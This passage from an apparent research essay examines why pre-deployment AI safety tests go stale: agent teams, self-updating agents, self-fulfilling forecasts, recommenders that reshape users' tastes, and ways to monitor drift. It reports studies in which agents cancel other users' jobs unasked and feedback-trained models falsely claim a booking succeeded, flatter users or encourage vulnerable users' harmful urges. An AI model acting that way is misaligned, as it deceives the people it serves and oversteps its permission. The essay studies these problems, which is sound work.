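The teams' software generally caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the gap was about 59 percentage points. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. The second job was a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, and on that job Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted the sepsis result by testing a single agent, or by testing a team on the other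 job.

The likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the software and were less likely than single agents to run the whole system on real data or to fix a danger they found. On the sepsis job, the average gap between teams and single agents shrinks from 24 points to 4 after adjusting for whether any agent tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours was given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, though it had to quote evidence for them.

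Srinivasan and colleagues also changed how the teams worked, which is better evidence about the cause. Having the agents review one another's code did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and giving the team a written safety specification brought the sepsis results back to about the level of a single agent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for the recommender. The study covers only Claude models and jobs in which safety conflicts with another goal.

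Agents that work for different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while the team achieved 30 percent when its agents could message each other and 7 percent when they could not. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen.

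Some agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A test with one agent and one user would not reveal that difference, because there would be no other users' jobs to cancel or shrink.

In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the patient in time and rebooked the person they displaced in 70.2 percent of cases, compared with 84.6 percent for a single agent. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them. Clearer instructions about booking raised the teams' overall success to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent. Teams can therefore overcome their disadvantage, but the remedies Paliskara and colleagues found differ from one setting to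 another. They measured how well the group was served, which is not the same as safety.

Agents that don't work as a team can also cause trouble when many of them react to the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Two other model families shifted in the same direction, but less completely. In a group of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

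All three experiments used simulated settings. They support the limited conclusion that a test of one agent can be accurate while agents are rare, but can become less relevant as people deploy more of them on the same calendars, budgets and roads. A trial of portfolio insurance with one fund would have had the same weakness.

### Does the system stay the same?

Use can change an AI system as well as its surroundings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Because the model is frozen, evaluators test the same model that people use.

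An agent can learn from use in two ways. It can save notes, instructions or tools to consult later, which leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, or the developer can keep training the weights on what happens in use. Problems are harder to fix in the second case, because no one knows how to reliably remove a bad behavior from the weights, whereas a bad note can be deleted.

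In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Two months later Cursor described how it retrains its coding model on real users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, those reactions include whether the user kept a suggested edit, and the company tests each new version before releasing it. Cursor had already used a similar method, with a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, for the model that suggests code as people type. Lee and colleagues point out a related problem for businesses that build on another company's model, which is that the supplier may update it without telling them.

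*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "self-evolving" for agents that update themselves from experience as they work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, including a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. At first it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. The researchers then let it work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and write down strategies that had helped. Given these notes, with no attack and no change to its weights, the agent refused only 54.4 percent of the harmful requests and successfully carried out 20.6 percent, up from 0.6 percent.

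An agent's notes can also mislead it about what people want. In another example from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds are associated with good reviews, and starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for them.

Training the weights can have a similar effect. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families as they trained themselves without safeguards. The models initially refused 96 to 99 percent of harmful requests, but their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 training steps.

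*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a more realistic setting. It uses Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to an invented person's email, calendar, health records and finances. One copy of each assistant could revise its own instructions, memory or tools after each task, and another copy could not. In one case, an assistant wrote itself a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

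In 3,435 attempts each, the assistants that could revise themselves had 1,105 safety failures (32 percent) and the frozen ones had 833 (24 percent). The researchers kept rewriting the tasks to find failures, so these are not failure rates for normal use. The same paper reports a larger gap, 316 failures in 720 tests against none for the frozen assistants, but the researchers selected those tests partly because the frozen assistants passed them. The gap between 32 and 24 percent is the fairer comparison, although the search for failures also affects it.

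*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes research in which experience from harmless tasks alone made agents easier to attack on later, riskier tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that agents can improve on average while a few get much worse, so an average score can hide the dangerous cases.

Most of these agents are research prototypes, and a company that sells one would presumably test its updates. But the results agree across quite different methods, and commercial agents already commonly save notes. I don't expect every agent to lose its safety training as fast as Shao's did, but testing an agent with an empty memory gives poor evidence of how the same agent will behave after six months of work.

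### Tests of what a system can do

One reply is that many important tests barely depend on the surroundings. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it would usually succeed at if it tried) from its propensities (how it tends to behave). Suppose evaluators find that a model can break into a piece of software without help. Users' habits and doctors' skills don't affect that result, which holds as long as the model's weights stay the same.

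The reply works well for abilities that evaluators have demonstrated, but less well when a model fails a test, because someone may later give it better tools or an easier environment. A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous is therefore less likely to keep holding than a finding that it can. The models that Elnaffar and Rashidi tested succeeded far more often in a shop redesigned for agents. In the selected tests in *SEABench*, assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools completed 47 percent of tasks, compared with 36 percent for frozen assistants with the same weights.

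Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that the harm a model causes also depends on how it interacts with its environment, not just on what it can do. The ability to exploit a software flaw is much less dangerous if everyone has already fixed it. Similarly, in the biology trial, models that had done well on biology benchmarks made at most a modest difference to what novices achieved in the laboratory.

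### Testing again every few months

Another reply is that tests do not have time to become badly outdated, because companies replace their models every few months and test each new one. This is a good answer to gradual changes in what people ask for, because when OpenAI simulates a deployment, it can use recent conversations, which include any habits people picked up from the last model.

Even a few months between evaluations can be too long. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as changes to the model's standing instructions. But for the kinds that varied most, the rate changed more between models than during a deployment, so testing at each release catches many of the biggest shifts.

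Agents that update themselves would need tests at every update, and there is some evidence that this can work. *DoppelVet* (2026) let agents rewrite themselves ten successive times. Without checks, safety got worse at some point in 30 percent of runs. When a checking system compared each new version with the old one before accepting it, that share fell to 0.4 percent, and the agents kept about 90 percent of their opportunities for safe updates. The safeguards in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* involved a larger tradeoff. They halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but also rejected 16.5 percent of the improvements.

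Testing each update against the one before has the same weakness as a moving baseline. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 percent of its compliance with safety rules at each update, too little for most tests to notice. After 50 updates it has

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

of its original compliance left, a loss of about 40 percent. For this reason Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend evaluating the whole sequence of updates as well as each one.

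Frequent testing also doesn't help with conditions that every test leaves out. A company that tests each new model as a single agent, with an expert checking its work, will not find out how teams of agents behave or what beginners fail to notice. Replacing a model doesn't undo the changes it caused, either. If doctors have lost practice or programmers are no longer willing to code by hand, that will still be true when the next model is evaluated.

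## Can training reward a system for changing its environment?

The option formula changed option prices, but nobody had repeatedly revised it to make it do so. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to raise a score. If the system can raise its score by making its environment easier to deal with, training may teach it to do so, even though no developer intended it.

### Side effects and incentives

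Suppose a news site scores its recommender by how often it correctly predicts which article a reader will click. Half of the site's 100 readers have varied tastes, and the recommender is right about them 60 percent of the time. The other half read only about one political party, and it is right about them 90 percent of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75 percent. If the developers raise its accuracy on the varied readers to 70 percent, its overall accuracy rises to 80 percent. But it also rises to 80 percent if 25 of the varied readers leave and its accuracy on each group stays the same.

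A recommender might drive readers away as a side effect of boring them. If losing those readers raises its score, it also has an incentive to drive them away, but this matters only if training can pick up the connection. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if a system would not learn to act on it however long it trained, and "revealed" if it would. Training that checks only whether the latest prediction was right tends to hide this incentive, because the benefit of losing a reader comes later.

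"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" uses the term in its title for distributional shift that a system causes itself, and does not treat such shift as always bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make drivers brake and so prevent the collision it predicts.

### How the training method can expose an incentive

Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

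| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the training to count only the current round, so the program should learn to defect. A program that cooperates fails this test because it gives up reward now for an easier environment later.

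Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test, but large populations often failed it when the researchers added population-based training. In this method, many learners train side by side, and the method regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that happens to cooperate most of the time scores about 0, while one that mostly defects scores about −0.5, so the method copies the cooperators even though each learner's own training still favours defecting.

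Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can fail without any such copying. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. A learner that tends to repeat its actions cooperates mostly in rounds that follow cooperation. Those rounds bring higher rewards, so the learner overestimates the value of cooperating.

The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next learner. Swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and copying after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

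Context swapping did not work well on a simulated news site, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. Krueger and colleagues built both reader responses into the simulation, so the results are not evidence about real readers. They do show that developers can change how a system learns to affect its users without changing the score they train it on.

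A company can also make this kind of selection by hand. If it tries several versions of a product for a month and keeps the one with the best figures, it may choose the version that changed its users most, even if its engineers trained every version to optimize only for the next click.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A system that only makes forecasts can still change its environment, because people act on forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money.

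Suppose the newspaper rewards accuracy with the quadratic score, a standard rule. For a forecast probability p, the forecaster earns

$$1-2(1-p)^2 \ \text{ if there is a run}, \qquad 1-2p^2 \ \text{ if there is none}.$$

If the forecast cannot affect the outcome, reporting the true probability earns the best score on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". In the newspaper example, though, the probability of a run depends on the forecast:

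$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-fulfilling, so each would be honest. The forecaster scores lowest at 60 percent, where the outcome is least predictable. It scores the same at 10 and 90 percent, so it has no incentive to choose the forecast that would probably save the bank. It scores highest by forecasting that a run is certain. This overstates the danger, but it makes a run more likely and therefore easier to predict.

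Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true probability earns the best score), including the quadratic score. Under any such rule, there are cases where only one forecast would be self-fulfilling, but a different forecast scores better. The best-scoring forecast is still close to the truth if forecasts have little influence on the outcome. For example, with two outcomes and the quadratic score, if raising the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the real probability by at most 1 point, the best-scoring forecast is within 5 points of the truth.

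With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a designer can find a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. The rule is impractical because it has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. The forecaster would still prefer some self-fulfilling forecasts to others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

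Developers can avoid the incentive by fitting each new forecast to people's reaction to the last one, and treating that reaction as fixed, as ordinary retraining does. If the process settles, the forecast is honest, but where it settles can depend on the first forecast. In the bank example, forecasts that start at 50 percent fall to 10, and forecasts that start at 70 percent rise to 90.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses a lender whose predictions affect repayment. Suppose that without a model, 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would repay, and that for each point a prediction is above or below 50 percent, actual repayment rises or falls by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on predictions of 75 and 25 percent, which match the actual rates. The model with the lowest average squared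 error instead predicts 83 and 17 percent, when the actual rates are 77 and 23. It exaggerates the difference between the groups because doing so makes borrowers more predictable.

The lender can reduce its error further by showing applicants one model and using another. If it publishes repayment predictions of 100 and 0 percent, actual repayment rates move to 80 and 20 percent, and it can privately use those rates as its own predictions. Its average squared error then falls from 0.18 to 0.16.

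Others have looked for ways to remove the incentive. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of scoring rules that removes it in a model with audits. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a bank run if the government guarantees deposits.

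These results concern idealised forecasters that know how people will react. A language model trained to predict text that already exists has no such incentive, because its predictions can't change the text. The incentive arises when developers score a system on forecasts that people read before the outcome is settled.

### Changing what people want

A recommender scored on engagement can raise its score by changing its users' tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards what they expected to see. Some tastes were easier to serve than others. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another maximised it over a whole series of recommendations. A third was also trained over the whole series, but it got extra reward for content that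 suited users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value judged by users' tastes at the time | Value judged by their original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted, with the extra reward | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The extra reward prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat.

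Carroll and colleagues also propose estimating such shifts before release, using a model of how tastes change that developers train on records of past users. In the simulation, this model ranked the recommenders correctly, but its estimate of the combined score for one of the recommenders without the extra reward was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers chose the setting so that a recommender would act on the incentive, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

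Making the system short-sighted does not reliably solve the problem either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so showing them increases its total reward only if it plans at least three steps ahead. But a short-sighted system will use clickbait, which gains clicks now and loses trust later, while a far-sighted one may not.

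The deeper difficulty is deciding which version of Bob should judge the result. A system that serves his original wishes may hold him to views he would have outgrown, while one that serves his final wishes has an incentive to shape them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the overly cautious objectives permits only policies that every possible version of the user would prefer to having no system, so in Bob's case the system does nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

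### Training on users' approval

Language models raise the same problem when developers train them on users' reactions, as Cursor does with its coding model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from another language model that played the users.

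In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users treated the model as a therapist and talked about harmful urges, such as drug use. When only 2 percent of users were gullible or over-dependent and rewarded it for encouraging those urges, the model learned to encourage them in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

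Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not detect the harmful behaviour: the model that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying but began discouraging users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

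Most of these behaviours exploit weaknesses that users already have. In the case closest to changing the environment, users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it at first and rate the model's later messages more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also trained models over longer conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Their results are therefore better evidence that models learn to exploit ratings than that they learn to change people over time.

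A model can also over-optimise while its weights stay the same. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases engagement but also toxicity. A test on a fixed set of prompts would miss this, because nobody reacts to the posts in such a test.

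### Evidence from real users

Since 2025, developers have published some results from live products. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's AI assistant partly to earn "love" reactions, the hearts that users give to about one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly this way received 28 percent more hearts than the ordinary one. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a correct one. They often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and with too much of this training, the model learned to repeat affectionate goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

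In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta repeatedly retrained the model to be more engaging, using conversations with earlier versions, and released eight versions after the public launch. Seven of those eight raised engagement in week-long randomised tests, and the largest gain in depth of engagement was 19.4 percent.

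Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model, which predicts how engaging people will find a reply, scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7 percent of comparisons based on users' conversations, but in only 43.7 percent of comparisons based on internal conversations. With real users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Meta concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

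As another safeguard, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) suggests predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is inflating and penalise it.

There is also evidence that a deployed recommender can learn from a change in its environment and make it last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a short-video platform. A campaign meant to weaken certain engagement loops showed users content that turned out to be very popular. The recommender learned from their response and reinforced those same loops after the campaign. This is a feedback loop, but the recommender was responding to demand the campaign had uncovered, so the experiment does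 not show that training had rewarded it for changing users' tastes.

Researchers can measure manipulation directly, but finding its cause is harder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3 percent of a model's replies about public policy when researchers explicitly steered it towards manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when the steering was not explicit. Researchers cannot tell from these figures whether the model learned such tactics from users' ratings, ordinary text or something else.

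The live products are good evidence that training on users' reactions can produce behaviour that developers did not want. But the evidence that a system will learn to change people because changed people give it more reward still comes mainly from simulations. Meta's tests could not show whether this happens, because they measured how much people used the chatbots over one week. Version 12 lowered engagement, so the company noticed and corrected the fault. A version that raised engagement by making people more dependent on the chatbot would have looked like an improvement.

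## How could the drift be detected?

Most monitoring of deployed models can catch a fall in performance, as Meta's tests did with version 12, but not harm that looks like an improvement. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, defines a harmful shift as one that makes a model perform much worse than it did under normal conditions. That definition works for a broken sensor or an ageing population, but a self-confirming effect can make performance look better, as in the radiotherapy example. In numerical experiments with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose area under the ROC curve rose by more than 0.1 after deployment.

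Monitors can also look for changes in the data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends formal tests of whether a hospital's patients have changed, alongside tests of whether the model has got worse. A test for changes in the patients can detect a shift that the model caused, but it can't identify the cause. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, points out that most definitions of drift ignore its cause. In Barboza's simulations, drifts with different causes left different patterns in the data, so the pattern is a clue to the cause. But to establish that a model caused a change, investigators need to know what would have happened without the model.

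### Before and after

The simplest way to look for drift is to compare the environment before and after deployment. But as MacKenzie accepts, if prices move towards a model after traders adopt it, that does not prove the model caused the change. The Chicago exchange opened just as the option formula appeared, and even Mixon's comparison with the 1870s could not fully separate their effects.

Measuring the change can also be difficult. While Polaroid's share price stayed at $37.50, the same option on it traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. Mark Rubinstein therefore had to average prices before he could test the formula, and he left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when he thought prices were artificial. The researchers who built the main database of American share prices found typing errors by looking for large price changes that reversed a month later. They relied on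 an earlier finding that one month's price change is nearly independent of the next. These choices were reasonable, but they put assumptions about prices into the data that economists used to test theories of prices.

AI developers face a similar problem when they use one model to grade another's replies. If a company upgrades the grader between two measurements, the measured failure rate can change even if nothing else has. To avoid this, the company should keep the old replies and have the same grader mark both the old and the new ones.

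### Crossed replay

A before-and-after comparison of an AI system mixes two changes, because the developer has usually updated the system while its users were changing their habits. Developers can separate the two by running both the launch version and the current version on both old and new cases. Suppose the failures per 10,000 cases are:

| | Cases from launch | Current cases |
|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 10 | 18 |
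| Current version | 6 | 12 |

The current version does better than the old one on both sets of cases, but the cases have become harder, which raised the old version's failure rate from 10 to 18. A company that compared only its launch figure of 10 with today's 12 might wrongly conclude that its updates had made the system slightly worse.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error in a similar way. With R for the failure rate,

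$$R(\text{new, now}) = R(\text{new, launch}) + \big[R(\text{new, now}) - R(\text{new, launch})\big].$$

Here 12 = 6 + 6. The first term is the new version's failure rate on the old cases, and the term in brackets comes from the change in cases. In their theory only the model changes the data, so the model causes all of the second term. In real records, that term also includes the effects of news, seasons and competitors' products. Crossed replay therefore separates changes in the system from changes in its environment, but it can't separate environmental changes caused by the system from those caused by outside events.

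Several things can spoil the comparison. If the developer trained the current version on the launch cases, it will do unusually well on them and the new cases will look harder than they are. The launch version also has to run with its original instructions, tools and safety filters. Long conversations are a problem because the user's later messages responded to the original version's replies, and the user might have written different messages to another version. OpenAI's simulated deployments mostly avoid this by regenerating only one reply.

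Replay also helps little when the cases stay the same but the people change. A colonoscopy recorded today may look just like one from 2021, even if the doctor has become worse at noticing what the software misses.

### Holdouts and spillover

Investigators can compare people who have the system with a holdout group that does not, over the same period. If a lottery decides who gets the system, outside events should affect both groups about equally. The main threat to the comparison is spillover, the system's effect on people who do not use it.

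Imagine a driving assistant that makes drivers less attentive. Half the drivers in one town use it and nobody in a second town does. The accidents per 1,000 drivers per year are:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the first town | 10 | 16 |
| Non-users in the first town | 10 | 14 |
| Drivers in the second town | 10 | 10 |

Users have 2 more accidents per 1,000 drivers than their neighbours in the holdout group, but the assistant has added 6 per 1,000 among users. The comparison understates the harm because inattentive users also hit people who don't have the assistant, adding 4 accidents per 1,000 drivers in the holdout group. A tester who assumes that group is unaffected will miss those 4. Across the whole town, the assistant has added an average of 5 accidents per 1,000 drivers.

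Spillover can also make a system look better than it is. If a navigation app saves its users two minutes each by sending them down a side road, but delays everyone else on that road by two minutes, users will do four minutes better than non-users. If the two groups are the same size, the average travel time across both is unchanged.

To measure both effects, researchers can draw lots twice, first to choose which towns get the system and then to choose which people get it within those towns. This takes many towns, because people in the same town share weather, roads and police. A standard correction divides the number of people by

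$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where m is the number of people per town and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 towns of 1,000 drivers and a ρ of only 0.01, the 20,000 drivers provide about as much information as 1,800 unrelated ones.

A company that intends to release a system everywhere can release it one town at a time, in random order. Towns that don't have the system yet then serve as a comparison for those that do. If accidents rise soon after each town's release, and the release dates differ, an outside event is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison ends when the last town gets the system, so a six-month rollout won't reveal a loss of skill that takes three years to develop.

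Some effects leave no untouched group to compare against. People in every town read the same web, so researchers can't keep one town's web free of AI writing. People may also refuse to go without the system, as METR found with its programmers.

### Recording predictions and varying them

When a system makes predictions about individuals, developers can estimate its influence more directly if they record its predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) show in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that ordinary records are often not enough, because most models always give the same prediction for the same facts. If a lender's model predicts a high risk of default for everyone with a low income, and many of them default, the cause could be the low income or the high interest rate they were charged because of the prediction. Without further assumptions, developers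 can't separate these two effects, however many such records they collect.

A little randomness can settle it. Take the earlier lender, for whom the default rate is 10 percent plus half the predicted rate. For otherwise similar borrowers, it sets the prediction at 8 or 12 percent by lot and charges interest accordingly. The first group defaults at a rate of 14 percent and the second at 16. The lots are the only systematic difference between the groups, so the effect of each predicted point is

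$$b = \frac{16-14}{12-8} = 0.5.$$

The lender would need about 5,000 borrowers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Once it knows b, it can work out how a new model would change defaults before using that model. Without b, its forecasts will go wrong whenever it changes models. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, if the effect is linear, the extra squared error grows with the square of b and with the square of the distance between the old and new predictions. If the new model's predictions are 10 points higher for everyone, forecasts based on the old records will be about 5 points too low.

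Developers can sometimes do without randomness. If a model labels people according to whether their score passes a cut-off, developers can compare people just above and just below it, as researchers did with Wisconsin's dropout scores. The estimate is good near the cut-off but poor elsewhere. Another method relies on the model being more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the risk of default changes with income in a straight line, but a lender's model predicts a curve. If actual defaults show a trace of the same curve, the predictions must have caused it. This inference depends on the straight-line assumption, which the lender can't easily check.

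*Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertisements to estimate how far a company can steer its users. In that study, moving an advertisement from the second position on the page to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, an increase of about 21 percent.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before training a model, to test whether predictions affect outcomes. They tried this on records from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Treating the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, they found an effect in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect was so small, and clicks so rare, that their test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000.

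Their test compares averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. If a warning makes half the students work harder and the other half give up, the average may not move. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that a negative result does not rule out such an effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a prediction about one person does not affect anyone else, so spillover is a problem here too.

Predictions can also change which cases arrive. Spammers, for instance, send more of whatever gets through a filter. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by making predictions follow an arbitrary timetable. For a spam filter, the test would let through one kind of message and block another, then swap the two every 1,000 messages, say. If the mix of incoming messages keeps changing with the swaps, the filter is causing the change,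 since outside events are unlikely to follow the same timetable.

In simulations, the test worked better with longer periods between swaps, which give a feedback loop time to develop. It worked less well when most cases went to the real model and only a few to the test. It raised a false alarm in up to 20 percent of runs with no shift caused by the model. The test also requires deliberately introducing mistakes, which might be acceptable in spam filtering but not in sepsis detection.

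### When advice changes the outcome

Drift is particularly hard to detect in hospitals because doctors are supposed to act on a model's warnings. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return to hospital within a month without extra care. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for 90 of them, which halves their risk. About 22 patients now return, so the share of correct warnings seems to have dropped from 40 to 22 percent, even though the model judged the patients correctly.

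One correction uses only the ten patients who got no follow-up and counts each as ten patients. If four of them are readmitted, the estimate returns to 40 in 100. This works only if those ten are typical of the flagged patients, and one more readmission among them would raise the estimate to 50 in 100. Monitoring also gets harder as doctors come to trust the model, because they leave fewer flagged patients without follow-up. If they follow up every flagged patient, the correction can't be made.

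In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared six ways of dealing with this, plus a naive monitor that ignored the doctors' actions. They simulated a sudden change in patients' risk and measured how soon each monitor raised an alarm. The naive monitor was the fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because its figures had already dropped when doctors began following the advice, but it was among the slowest in other settings.

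The most powerful approach used a model that makes two predictions for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment and one without. The monitor compares the outcome with the prediction for the care the patient received, and checks whether the predictions are too confident for any group of patients. Treatment then no longer distorts the comparison, as long as the hospital has recorded everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's risk. However, an alarm is hard to interpret because the model may have been overconfident about a small group from the start.

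Choosing follow-up partly at random sped up detection when the change affected patients who got a follow-up and slowed it when the change affected those who did not. Some of the other methods also need a separate study, between release and the start of monitoring, to learn how doctors respond to the model. The findings can go out of date. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a sepsis alert that led doctors to order antibiotics more often and sooner. How they responded to an alert depended on their past experience with the system, so their behaviour is likely to keep changing.

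All of these monitors check whether the predictions are right, which is a different question from whether patients are better off. Boeken and colleagues define the "deployment effect" as the difference in average outcome between using the system and not using it:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{system on}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{system off}].$$

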